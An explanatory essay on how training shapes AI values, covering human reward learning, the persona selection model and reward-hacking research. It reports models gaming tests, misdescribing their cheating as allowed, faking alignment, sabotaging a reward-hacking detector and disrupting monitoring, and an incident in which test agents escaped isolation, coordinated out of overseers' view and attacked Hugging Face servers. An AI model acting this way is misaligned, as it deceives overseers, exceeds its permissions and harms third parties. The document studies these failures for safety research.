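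The two stages of AI training are less separate than they used to be. During reinforcement learning, the model produces the attempts it learns from, so its habits affect its later training, somewhat as the baby's do. Developers also now train models on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), it is unclear whether anyone still has a base model (one trained only by prediction) that can barely reason step by step.

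### Do people learn their values from language?

Millidge believes that people first learn most of their values as concepts, from what others say and write, and attach reward to them afterward. Millidge argues that the innate rewards for food, warmth and safety give little guidance to someone who already has all three, and that no circuit in the brainstem recognizes justice. But children hear adults call some acts fair and others selfish, and they learn these concepts much as they learn what a chair is, because the concepts help them predict what people will say and do. Adults also praise children who act fairly, so the brain learns to put a high value on fairness itself, and the child begins to choose fair acts.

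In this account, prediction can change what someone wants without any new reward. Suppose the brain represents each concept as a point in a space, and concepts that people mention together lie close together. For example, someone might value recycling at 8 and cycling to work at 0. Their friends keep mentioning the two together, until the point for cycling has moved halfway toward the point for recycling. If value changes evenly along the line between them, the person now values cycling at 4, despite never having tried it. Millidge thinks this is why people hold bundles of logically unrelated political opinions, and why propaganda can work by repetition alone.

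Language models may extend their rewards in a similar way. Millidge gives the example of an early version of ChatGPT, which would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. Raters had probably never scored such songs, so the model must have generalized from topics it associated with the two politicians.

Byrnes objects that innate rewards don't stop once people are fed and warm. Adults with full stomachs still want to impress their friends, and he considers impressing them the same kind of innate reward as eating when hungry. He suspects that this reward also lies behind many of people's wishes to have certain desires. Someone may enjoy the thought of studying Swahili, partly because of how it would look to others, but dislike the studying, and so keep intending to study without ever doing it.

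The cycling example shows where the two disagree. Cycling reached a value of 4 without any reward. If the rides bring no reward, and each ride corrects half the error, the value falls to 2 and then 1. If the friends' approval is worth 4 per ride, the value stays at 4. Language can supply the concept either way, but in Byrnes's view innate drives largely determine which concepts people keep caring about.

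Millidge and Byrnes disagree less than this suggests. Millidge agrees that innate rewards shape adults considerably and that status is directly rewarding, but adds that people seek status through whatever their culture admires, so the same drive could produce a monk in one place and a banker in another. Byrnes agrees that a value can become independent of its origins. He thinks social drives and his circumstances first taught him to act with integrity, but he now has some desire to do so even when he is sure that nobody would find out.

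If Millidge is right, a model that learns from human text will pick up human value concepts by default, and reward only has to attach to the right ones. The text would then matter more than how often the reward arrives or whether it runs out. Designers could also leave out the drives for status and survival that make people dangerous. Another critic doubts that text is such a good source of values, because the values people write about most may just be the ones that spread best.

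If Byrnes is right, a learner without social drives could understand exactly what people mean by fairness without wanting to be fair. The reward function would then matter more than anything else. But his argument is about an AI that learns the way a brain does. He told Millidge that if he expected more training to make language models as capable as people, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus.

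### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a view of language models that fits well with Millidge's view of people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic and credit the basic idea to several earlier writers. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and robots, and that later training mainly refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. On this view, developers should predict what a training example will do to the model by asking what sort of character would have given that answer.

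In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then also stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The persona selection model explains this by treating each training example as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the speaker lives in the 19th century. A speaker from that time uses an archaic bird name half the time, and a modern speaker does so once in 1,000 times. The rule for updating the odds is

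new odds = old odds × (chance that a 19th-century speaker says this ÷ chance that a modern speaker does)

so each archaic name multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.001 = 500.

| Archaic names in training | Odds that the speaker is from the 19th century | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 500 to 999 | 33% |
| Two | 250,000 to 999 | 99.6% |

A speaker from the 1880s would also give a different number of states, so the model does too, although nobody trained it on geography. Marks and colleagues think real training follows this rule only loosely. The same reasoning would explain why a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave elsewhere.

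Plain statements about a character can have a similar effect. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of a sentence saying that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on examples of this. Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text and found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of malign AI made it behave worse. The text is therefore a difference that matters by the standard used here, because changing it affected the assistant's behavior even after later training.

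Some evidence comes from behavior that developers probably didn't reward. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes human-like behavior as the default and says that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way.

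Lu and colleagues also found evidence inside the models, where a direction in their activity separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists after pretraining alone, when it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. But researchers may recognize concepts left over from pretraining more easily than ones that later training created, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

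A commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than wicked, so a model that learned to write such code but still behaved well would have seemed to fit the theory too. The commenter conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away. Still, the calculation above gives a striking answer only because of the probabilities it assumes, and nobody knows the real ones. Correctly predicting new results would support the theory better than explaining old ones.

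Marks and colleagues leave open whether understanding the Assistant character is enough to predict everything a model does. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the character for its own reasons. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, defends a view close to the second, arguing that predicting something doesn't usually turn the predictor into that thing, so the friendly character is a mask over something that isn't very human-like.

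A third possibility lies between these. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. Each character could be quite ordinary and need not care about engagement, but the model as a whole would pursue it. The switching mechanism might be very simple, and its aim would probably resemble whatever the developers had rewarded.

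Two small experiments point in different directions. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the request as if it were part of a data file. A pure text predictor might do this, but it is hard to reconcile with a hidden agent that always pursues its own goals. In the other experiment, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem if a coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The text breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than its own. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model usually gave each outcome about the same chance. The Assistant's preferences, or something that shares them, had affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

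### How far does reinforcement learning move a model?

Marks and colleagues expect their theory to fit less well if later training teaches models enough new things. The amount of later training has grown quickly. Lambert compares how many GPU-hours developers used for each stage of training in three models. A GPU-hour is one specialized chip running for an hour.

| Model | Pretraining (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining |
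|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | About 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 | About 7.1 | More than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 | About 0.44 | About 4 times |

The last ratio is an estimate, because the developer, Thinking Machines, didn't say how many chips it used for pretraining. Measuring in GPU-hours also exaggerates the role of reinforcement learning, since the chips spend much of that stage generating attempts and do fewer calculations per hour.

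The largest companies publish less, but they seem to have moved in the same direction. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from later training. Lambert also reproduces the firm's estimate that between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67 to 7 percent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing, while reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5 to 55 percent. The figures for recent quarters are projections, and all the figures cover everything the two companies run, so they don't give the ratio for any single model.

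Computing time measures how much work developers do, which can differ greatly from how much the model changes. Beam's training included over 100 million attempts. If each had earned a pass-or-fail score, 100 million scores would fit in 12.5 megabytes.

Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning. Only 5 to 30 percent of the weights had changed. When the researchers repeated the training but let only those weights change, they got almost the same model. In a model with 7 billion weights, that share would still be 350 million to 2.1 billion weights. A small internal change can also have large effects on behavior, as the experiments with Claude's emotion vectors showed.

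*RL's Razor*, by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), compares how much models forget when they learn new tasks by reinforcement learning or by imitating example answers. Both methods could teach the task equally well, but the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their older abilities.

A toy version of their experiment helps explain why. A small network is shown a handwritten digit and, if the digit is even, has to answer with any even digit. Suppose it already answers a picture of a 4 with "4" or "6" nine times in ten, and with "3" otherwise. Reinforcement learning trains the network on its own answers, so it only has to make "3" less likely. If the example answers used "0" for every even digit, imitation would have to replace nearly all of the network's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far training had moved a model's answers on the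 new task from its original ones, whichever method was used.

Neither experiment measured values, and both came before training runs as large as Beam's. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining teach models anything truly new. Marks and colleagues cite one experiment in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

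Byrnes estimated in 2025 that imitation accounts for about 99 percent of the competent behavior of current models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he illustrates this with a guess about a model's chance of producing a difficult proof. The chance might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on ratings, and 30 percent after training with automatic checkers. Pretraining would then double the chance about 156 times and all the later training about 8 times, so pretraining would account for 95 percent of the doublings, slightly less than his estimate.

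This way of counting can make reward seem less important for values than it is. The last 8 doublings multiply the probability by 300. The same increase would take a character from one in 1,000 of the pretrained model's conversations to 30 percent of them. Nearly everything about that character would have come from pretraining, but users would meet it mainly because of the reward.

### Does the protection from human text last?

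If reward mostly selects among characters a model has already learned to simulate, many of the differences between this reward and human rewards matter less. A model that gets the same reward for its thousandth passed test as for its first may still be simulating a programmer who knows when a job is finished. Ratings that favor flattery would bring out a familiar, human kind of flatterer, whose behavior developers already understand fairly well.

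Marks and colleagues also give a reason this might continue. A language model already has the machinery to simulate people who pursue goals, and adapting it should be easier than building something new, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Networks can still learn to pursue goals from reward alone, as DeepMind's programs did when they mastered chess and Go without human games. In 2025, as companies greatly increased later training, Marks and colleagues didn't find that the Assistant's character had become a worse guide to how models behave. This was an impression rather than a measurement, and it predates the largest runs in the table.

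They think the theory is more likely to fail if developers train models for jobs that no human-like character could do, such as directly running hundreds of factories at once. Reward could also change a character without replacing it. A model might go on describing itself as honest while training gradually widened what it counted as honest, first to include convenient phrasing and then claims it hadn't checked.

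Byrnes expects the protection to weaken because automatic checkers reward success by any means. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of every 100 ways a pretrained model might behave, 60 are kind and stay kind, 3 are treacherous (kind only until betrayal benefits the model), and 37 are rude or incoherent. Training on ratings can remove the 37, but the other two groups look the same to a rater, so the treacherous share rises only from 3 to about 5 percent. Training on difficult tasks then favors the treacherous group whenever lying or cheating helps. If each round of training raises that group's odds by 10 percent, its share reaches 47 percent after 30 rounds and 94 percent after 60.

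If each round raised the odds by only 1 percent, the share would still be about 6 percent after 30 rounds. The danger therefore depends on both how often the tasks reward dishonesty and how many rounds there are. Byrnes expects developers to fix some of the faulty tests that models have exploited, but he doubts that they can remove the advantage completely. If he is right, a flaw in the reward that hardly mattered in 2024 could matter a great deal after much longer training.

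In a discussion below *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes extends this to AI that makes discoveries over long periods. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years, then checking whether they have built up new sciences, as people did. Some process would have to select which new ideas to keep, and he thinks it could work only by favoring those that get results. Over the centuries, this selection would replace more and more of what the models had learned from human text.

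A commenter replied that people in the same box would also keep whatever worked, but they would still have their social instincts. A model that imitated people well enough might keep something similar. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that carries over to completely new subjects. They disagree partly about whether a model can learn from text how people learn, or only what the writers already knew.

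Researchers could test whether the protection fades by pretraining two models, one on text with many more stories about trustworthy AI, and then training copies of each with two different reward functions. They would test all four models at intervals during a very long run of reinforcement learning. If models pretrained on the same text behaved alike at first, but models trained with the same reward function behaved alike by the end, the influence of the text would have faded.

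## What happens to values when the learner can cheat its reward?

During training, a model may produce wrong answers that a faulty test accepts, and the reward then strengthens the behavior that produced them. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. People can cheat their reward functions too, with drugs and, in a few cases, with electrical stimulation of the brain. A learner that cheats picks up at least that habit, and it may also learn something more general about rules and the people who set them.

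### Electrodes and drugs

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrode was in the septal area, a region deep in the brain, rats pressed the lever with no reward other than the current, one of them more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. In a later experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, rats could press for food or for current for only one hour a day, and some chose the current until they starved.

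One of the few human cases is a woman whose doctors implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported in 1986 that she found the current also aroused her sexually. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to get more current. Yet at times she begged her family to limit her access, though she always demanded the device back soon afterward. The current seems to have given her a very strong new desire without erasing the old ones.

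Drugs act on some of the same circuits without surgery. In a large US survey that Anthony, Warner and Kessler analyzed in 1994, 32 percent of people who had ever used tobacco had become dependent on it at some point, compared with 23 percent for heroin, 17 percent for cocaine, 15 percent for alcohol and 9 percent for cannabis. Most people who tried one of these drugs never became dependent, and others never try them because they foresee the danger. Circumstances also matter. Lee Robins followed up US soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only about one in eight became addicted again within three years of coming home.

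The brain's reward system is hard to cheat, partly because people cannot reach into their own hypothalamus and change what it rewards. Drugs are easier to get than electrodes, but they damage people's health, cost money and upset friends and family. Other brain circuits respond to illness and disapproval, and many of these keep working when a drug artificially triggers one circuit.

A model in training faces fewer obstacles to cheating than a person does. Its grader is often a short program or another language model, and the same grader may score thousands of its attempts. A failed attempt to cheat also scores no worse than a failed honest attempt. Suppose a model can solve a coding task honestly one time in ten, but can fool the tests with a trick six times in ten. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, cheating earns 0.6 on average and honest work earns 0.1. A student with the same odds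 might lose 5 whenever a teacher notices the copied answers. Copying would then average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so the student would do better by working honestly.

### How often do models cheat?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes went outside those limits or broke an explicit rule without being prompted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

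With that many runs, chance alone could produce a gap of about four percentage points between two models, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another language model to find the cheating, which probably missed some cases.

AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. NIST, the US standards agency, however, describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic altered common tests so that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The two findings may be compatible, because a more capable model is more likely to find a cheat when nothing else can pass, but less likely to need one when the task can be solved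 honestly.

In another evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, could not confidently assess the model's abilities (Fortune, 2026).

When AISI also asked models about their cheating afterward, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted what they had done, they often said it was allowed. Some may really have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway. A model that misreads a rule and one that knowingly breaks it can take the same action and receive the same reward, but they may learn different things from it.

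### What else does a model learn when it learns to cheat?

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, from Anthropic and Redwood Research, studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They started with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to fool coding tests, either in its instructions or through further training on invented documents, such as articles about the tricks. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks. One trick ended the program early in a way that the grader counted as success. Another gave the tests an object that counted as equal to anything.

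The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who wanted to do harm, and pretended to share its developers' aims. Its reasoning showed this pretense in half of its responses to a simple question about its goals.

The researchers also asked the model to work on the code for their own project, including a tool for detecting reward hacking. In 12 percent of attempts, it tried to sabotage the work. The detection tools it wrote were on average only 65 percent as effective as those written by a model that had not learned to cheat.

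The tests had rewarded the model only for a few programming tricks, yet it also engaged in sabotage and deceived people about its goals. This fits the idea that a rewarded act is evidence about what sort of character the model is playing. But the researchers had told the model about the tricks and chosen tasks where they worked, so the experiment shows that cheating can lead to other misbehavior, not how often it does in ordinary training.

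Adding the usual training on human ratings of chat answers only partly helped. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled this training, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, including in the sabotage test. A developer who tested it only in conversation might have thought the problem was solved.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked better:

- preventing the model from cheating in the first place
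- making the safety training more varied, so that it covers more than chat
- telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, which they call inoculation prompting

The first remedy requires tasks on which the tricks fail. thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* notes that an easier alternative, letting the model cheat and then removing the examples of cheating from the training data, didn't work. The remaining examples apparently still passed on the model's new tendencies. When the tricks worked only half the time, the harm was about half as large, so developers could benefit from fixing many faulty tests even if they can't find them all.

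One reader of thezvi's post was less hopeful and argued that if a hack is by definition a route the designers didn't foresee, preventing hacks will get harder as models become better programmers than the people who write the tests. Varied safety training has a different weakness, according to thezvi, because it may correct the model's behavior only on the kinds of task it covers.

### A replication on open models

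Outside researchers could not repeat the original experiment exactly because they had no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so a team at AISI rebuilt it with models whose weights anyone can download. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used two sizes of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The team trained the models on programming contest problems with deliberate loopholes, then gave them six tests of misbehavior. A response counted as misbehavior only if it showed clear ill intent, such as a deliberate attempt to harm or deceive someone.

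When invented documents were the models' only source of information about the tricks, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows four Olmo runs, two for each size, on the two tests with the most misbehavior.

| Model | Tried to frame a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Average over all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
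| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

In the first row, the test about framing a colleague accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points in the average. The model misbehaved much less on the other tests, so it had not become broadly malicious.

Golechha and colleagues also trained the same models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model misbehaved clearly more when it had been able to cheat. The smaller one misbehaved somewhat more even after training without loopholes, so it is less certain how much of its misbehavior came from cheating. When the instructions described the tricks but asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat, but the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved hardly more than before.

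In two of the replication's four models, the invented documents alone increased misbehavior, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase in the original study. Some of the change in the replication may therefore have come from text about cheating rather than from rewards for it.

Golechha and colleagues' models cheated consistently but misbehaved inconsistently elsewhere. This could mean that the original result depended on something particular to Anthropic's models or training, or that these open models are generally less prone to this kind of spread. The team also trained on examples of insecure code, a better-known way to produce the spread, and this raised the larger Olmo model's average by only about 4 points. The effects of cheating in the table are not especially small by comparison.

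The models' written reasoning suggests another possible explanation. Some models reasoned as if they would solve the problem honestly, then cheated anyway. This happened more often when training more strongly penalized drifting from the starting model. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a trick the model doesn't put into words may be more like a memorized move, with less effect on the rest of its behavior. They base this on only a few training runs, but it fits the results of inoculation prompting, which also suggest that the effect of cheating depends on how the model interprets it.

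### When the rules allow it

Inoculation prompting is the most informative remedy for understanding values, because it leaves the rewards unchanged. MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the model's instructions during training that presented cheating as acceptable. One version asked the model to cheat whenever it could, to help the researchers understand their training tasks. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misbehavior on the unrelated tests was 75 to 90 percent lower than without the added line.

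The tests rewarded the same tricks in both cases, so a description of the reward function alone could not have predicted the difference. Without permission, the model was rewarded for doing something it had reason to think its developers didn't want, whereas with permission it was rewarded for following instructions. According to thezvi, developers can either stop rewarding acts the model regards as bad or change whether it regards them as bad.

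People also judge an act partly by whether the rules allow it. A basketball team losing in the last minute often fouls on purpose to stop the clock. The other team gets free throws, and hardly anyone thinks the player who fouled is dishonest.

Other cases are harder to classify. In a 2010 World Cup quarter-final, Luis Suárez of Uruguay used his hands to stop a Ghana shot that would have gone in. The referee sent him off and awarded a penalty kick, which Ghana missed, and Uruguay went on to win. Some people thought Suárez had cheated, while others thought he had accepted the punishment the rules set for a handball. The first group would have more reason to distrust him in a business deal. A young player who watched the match might likewise learn either that cheating works or that a sending-off is sometimes worth it.

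Permitting a behavior can make it more common. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment in which Israeli day-care centers introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about being late and now saw it as a service they could pay for. The fine probably didn't make them less honest in other ways.

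Something similar could happen with inoculation prompting. In the replication, models learned to cheat soonest when their instructions asked them to. A developer who uses the method may prevent cheating from spreading into sabotage but still end up with a model that is very good at cheating.

Researchers disagree about how much the method solves. Vie, who tests models for weaknesses at OpenAI, welcomed the finding because it shows that developers can break the link between cheating and malice. Oliver Habryka replied that developers can hardly tell a model that cheating is fine on a task where the result matters. Vie answered that people should be able to check the results of such tasks in other ways. But as thezvi points out, many important results are hard to check, especially if the model is good at making bad work look good.

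Habryka also argued that the experiment concerns only one route to harmful behavior. A model with some ambitious goal might still seek power because power is useful, whether or not it learned to think of itself as a cheat. The experiment didn't test this, so inoculation prompting could work as intended without reducing that danger.

In the replication, Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model six times, once with nothing added to its training instructions and once with each of five added lines, which ranged from forbidding cheating to requesting it. The model learned to cheat every time. On the tests about framing a colleague and disrupting monitoring, it misbehaved most when the instructions had allowed or encouraged cheating, the opposite of what the original study found.

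However, the team did only one training run for each wording. In the table above, two runs with the same settings scored 65 and 39 percent on the same test, so it's hard to judge an instruction's effect from a single run. The team also used a penalty for drifting, which it later found tends to reduce misbehavior, so there was less for the instructions to prevent. The result is a reason to doubt that inoculation works on every model, but it's weaker evidence than the original finding. A better test would use several runs for each wording, on a model that misbehaves strongly without the added line.

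### Does cheating teach a model to care about the grader?

A model that has learned to fool tests might come to care more about satisfying graders in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, automatic graders reward one of two interchangeable ways of writing a piece of code, while OpenAI's leaders prefer the other. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

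If the first copy uses the first style in 80 percent of its programs and the second copy uses it in 20 percent, the "grader gap" is 60 percentage points. A model whose choice of style didn't depend on who liked it would have a gap of about zero, and one that favored the style OpenAI's leaders liked would have a negative gap. The comparison is necessary because a model might use one style more often only because it has read a lot about it.

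Redwood Research had separately trained a version of GPT-OSS to be a habitual reward hacker. Its gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, in versions without safety training. o3's choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.

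The same method affected honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool. Whether a late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finished tasks. An early version's behavior depended much less on that belief. A model like the late version might behave well in every test of honesty simply because it expects graders to reward honesty.

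These results are evidence of reward-seeking, but they don't contradict Turner's prediction about models that would rather get reward without doing the task. The models tested still did their tasks, in the style they thought would score well. The measurement also can't show whether a model wants a high score for its own sake.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had meant to keep the agents separate from one another and off the internet, but they found a way to exchange messages, and many helped break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

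OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that they couldn't solve in the intended way. They could already produce the right answer by cheating, but thought an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

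The agents were mistaken about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version OpenAI used didn't check how an agent had found the answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. What they did next varied:

- One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."
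- Another wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. It went ahead after a different agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorization.
- A third called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and refused to join.
- One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private data set to request access. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first one complied.

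But refusals were rare. At the height of the attack, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board took part. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts seldom changed what agents did. In their search, only three to six agents had considered alerting a person, and none tried to.

OpenAI then looked for the origins of this behavior in training. Its technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which strengthened the behavior. OpenAI found that complex cheating like this became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. OpenAI says the rewards "may have contributed" to what the agents did later.

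This is the sequence we would expect if rewarded cheating spreads to new situations, but the incident can't establish that it did. MacDiarmid and colleagues could compare their model with an otherwise identical one that was never rewarded for cheating, but OpenAI has described no such model. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and either could help explain why so many joined in. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they warn that it may have made mistakes or misled them.

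The incident fits poorly with the idea that each agent wanted only the highest score for itself. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might give the others useful information. Several of them thought their own chances were close to zero, so they had little to lose, but others still had a lot of time left. In their reasoning, they wrote about helping their "peers" and the "collective". OpenAI thinks the habit of working together through unofficial channels came from training in which cooperating with other agents is useful. If so, rewards for teamwork produced something like loyalty, and the agents extended it to a group that was cheating.

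The models' behavior also depended strongly on their instructions. The agents in the incident ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products. OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold.
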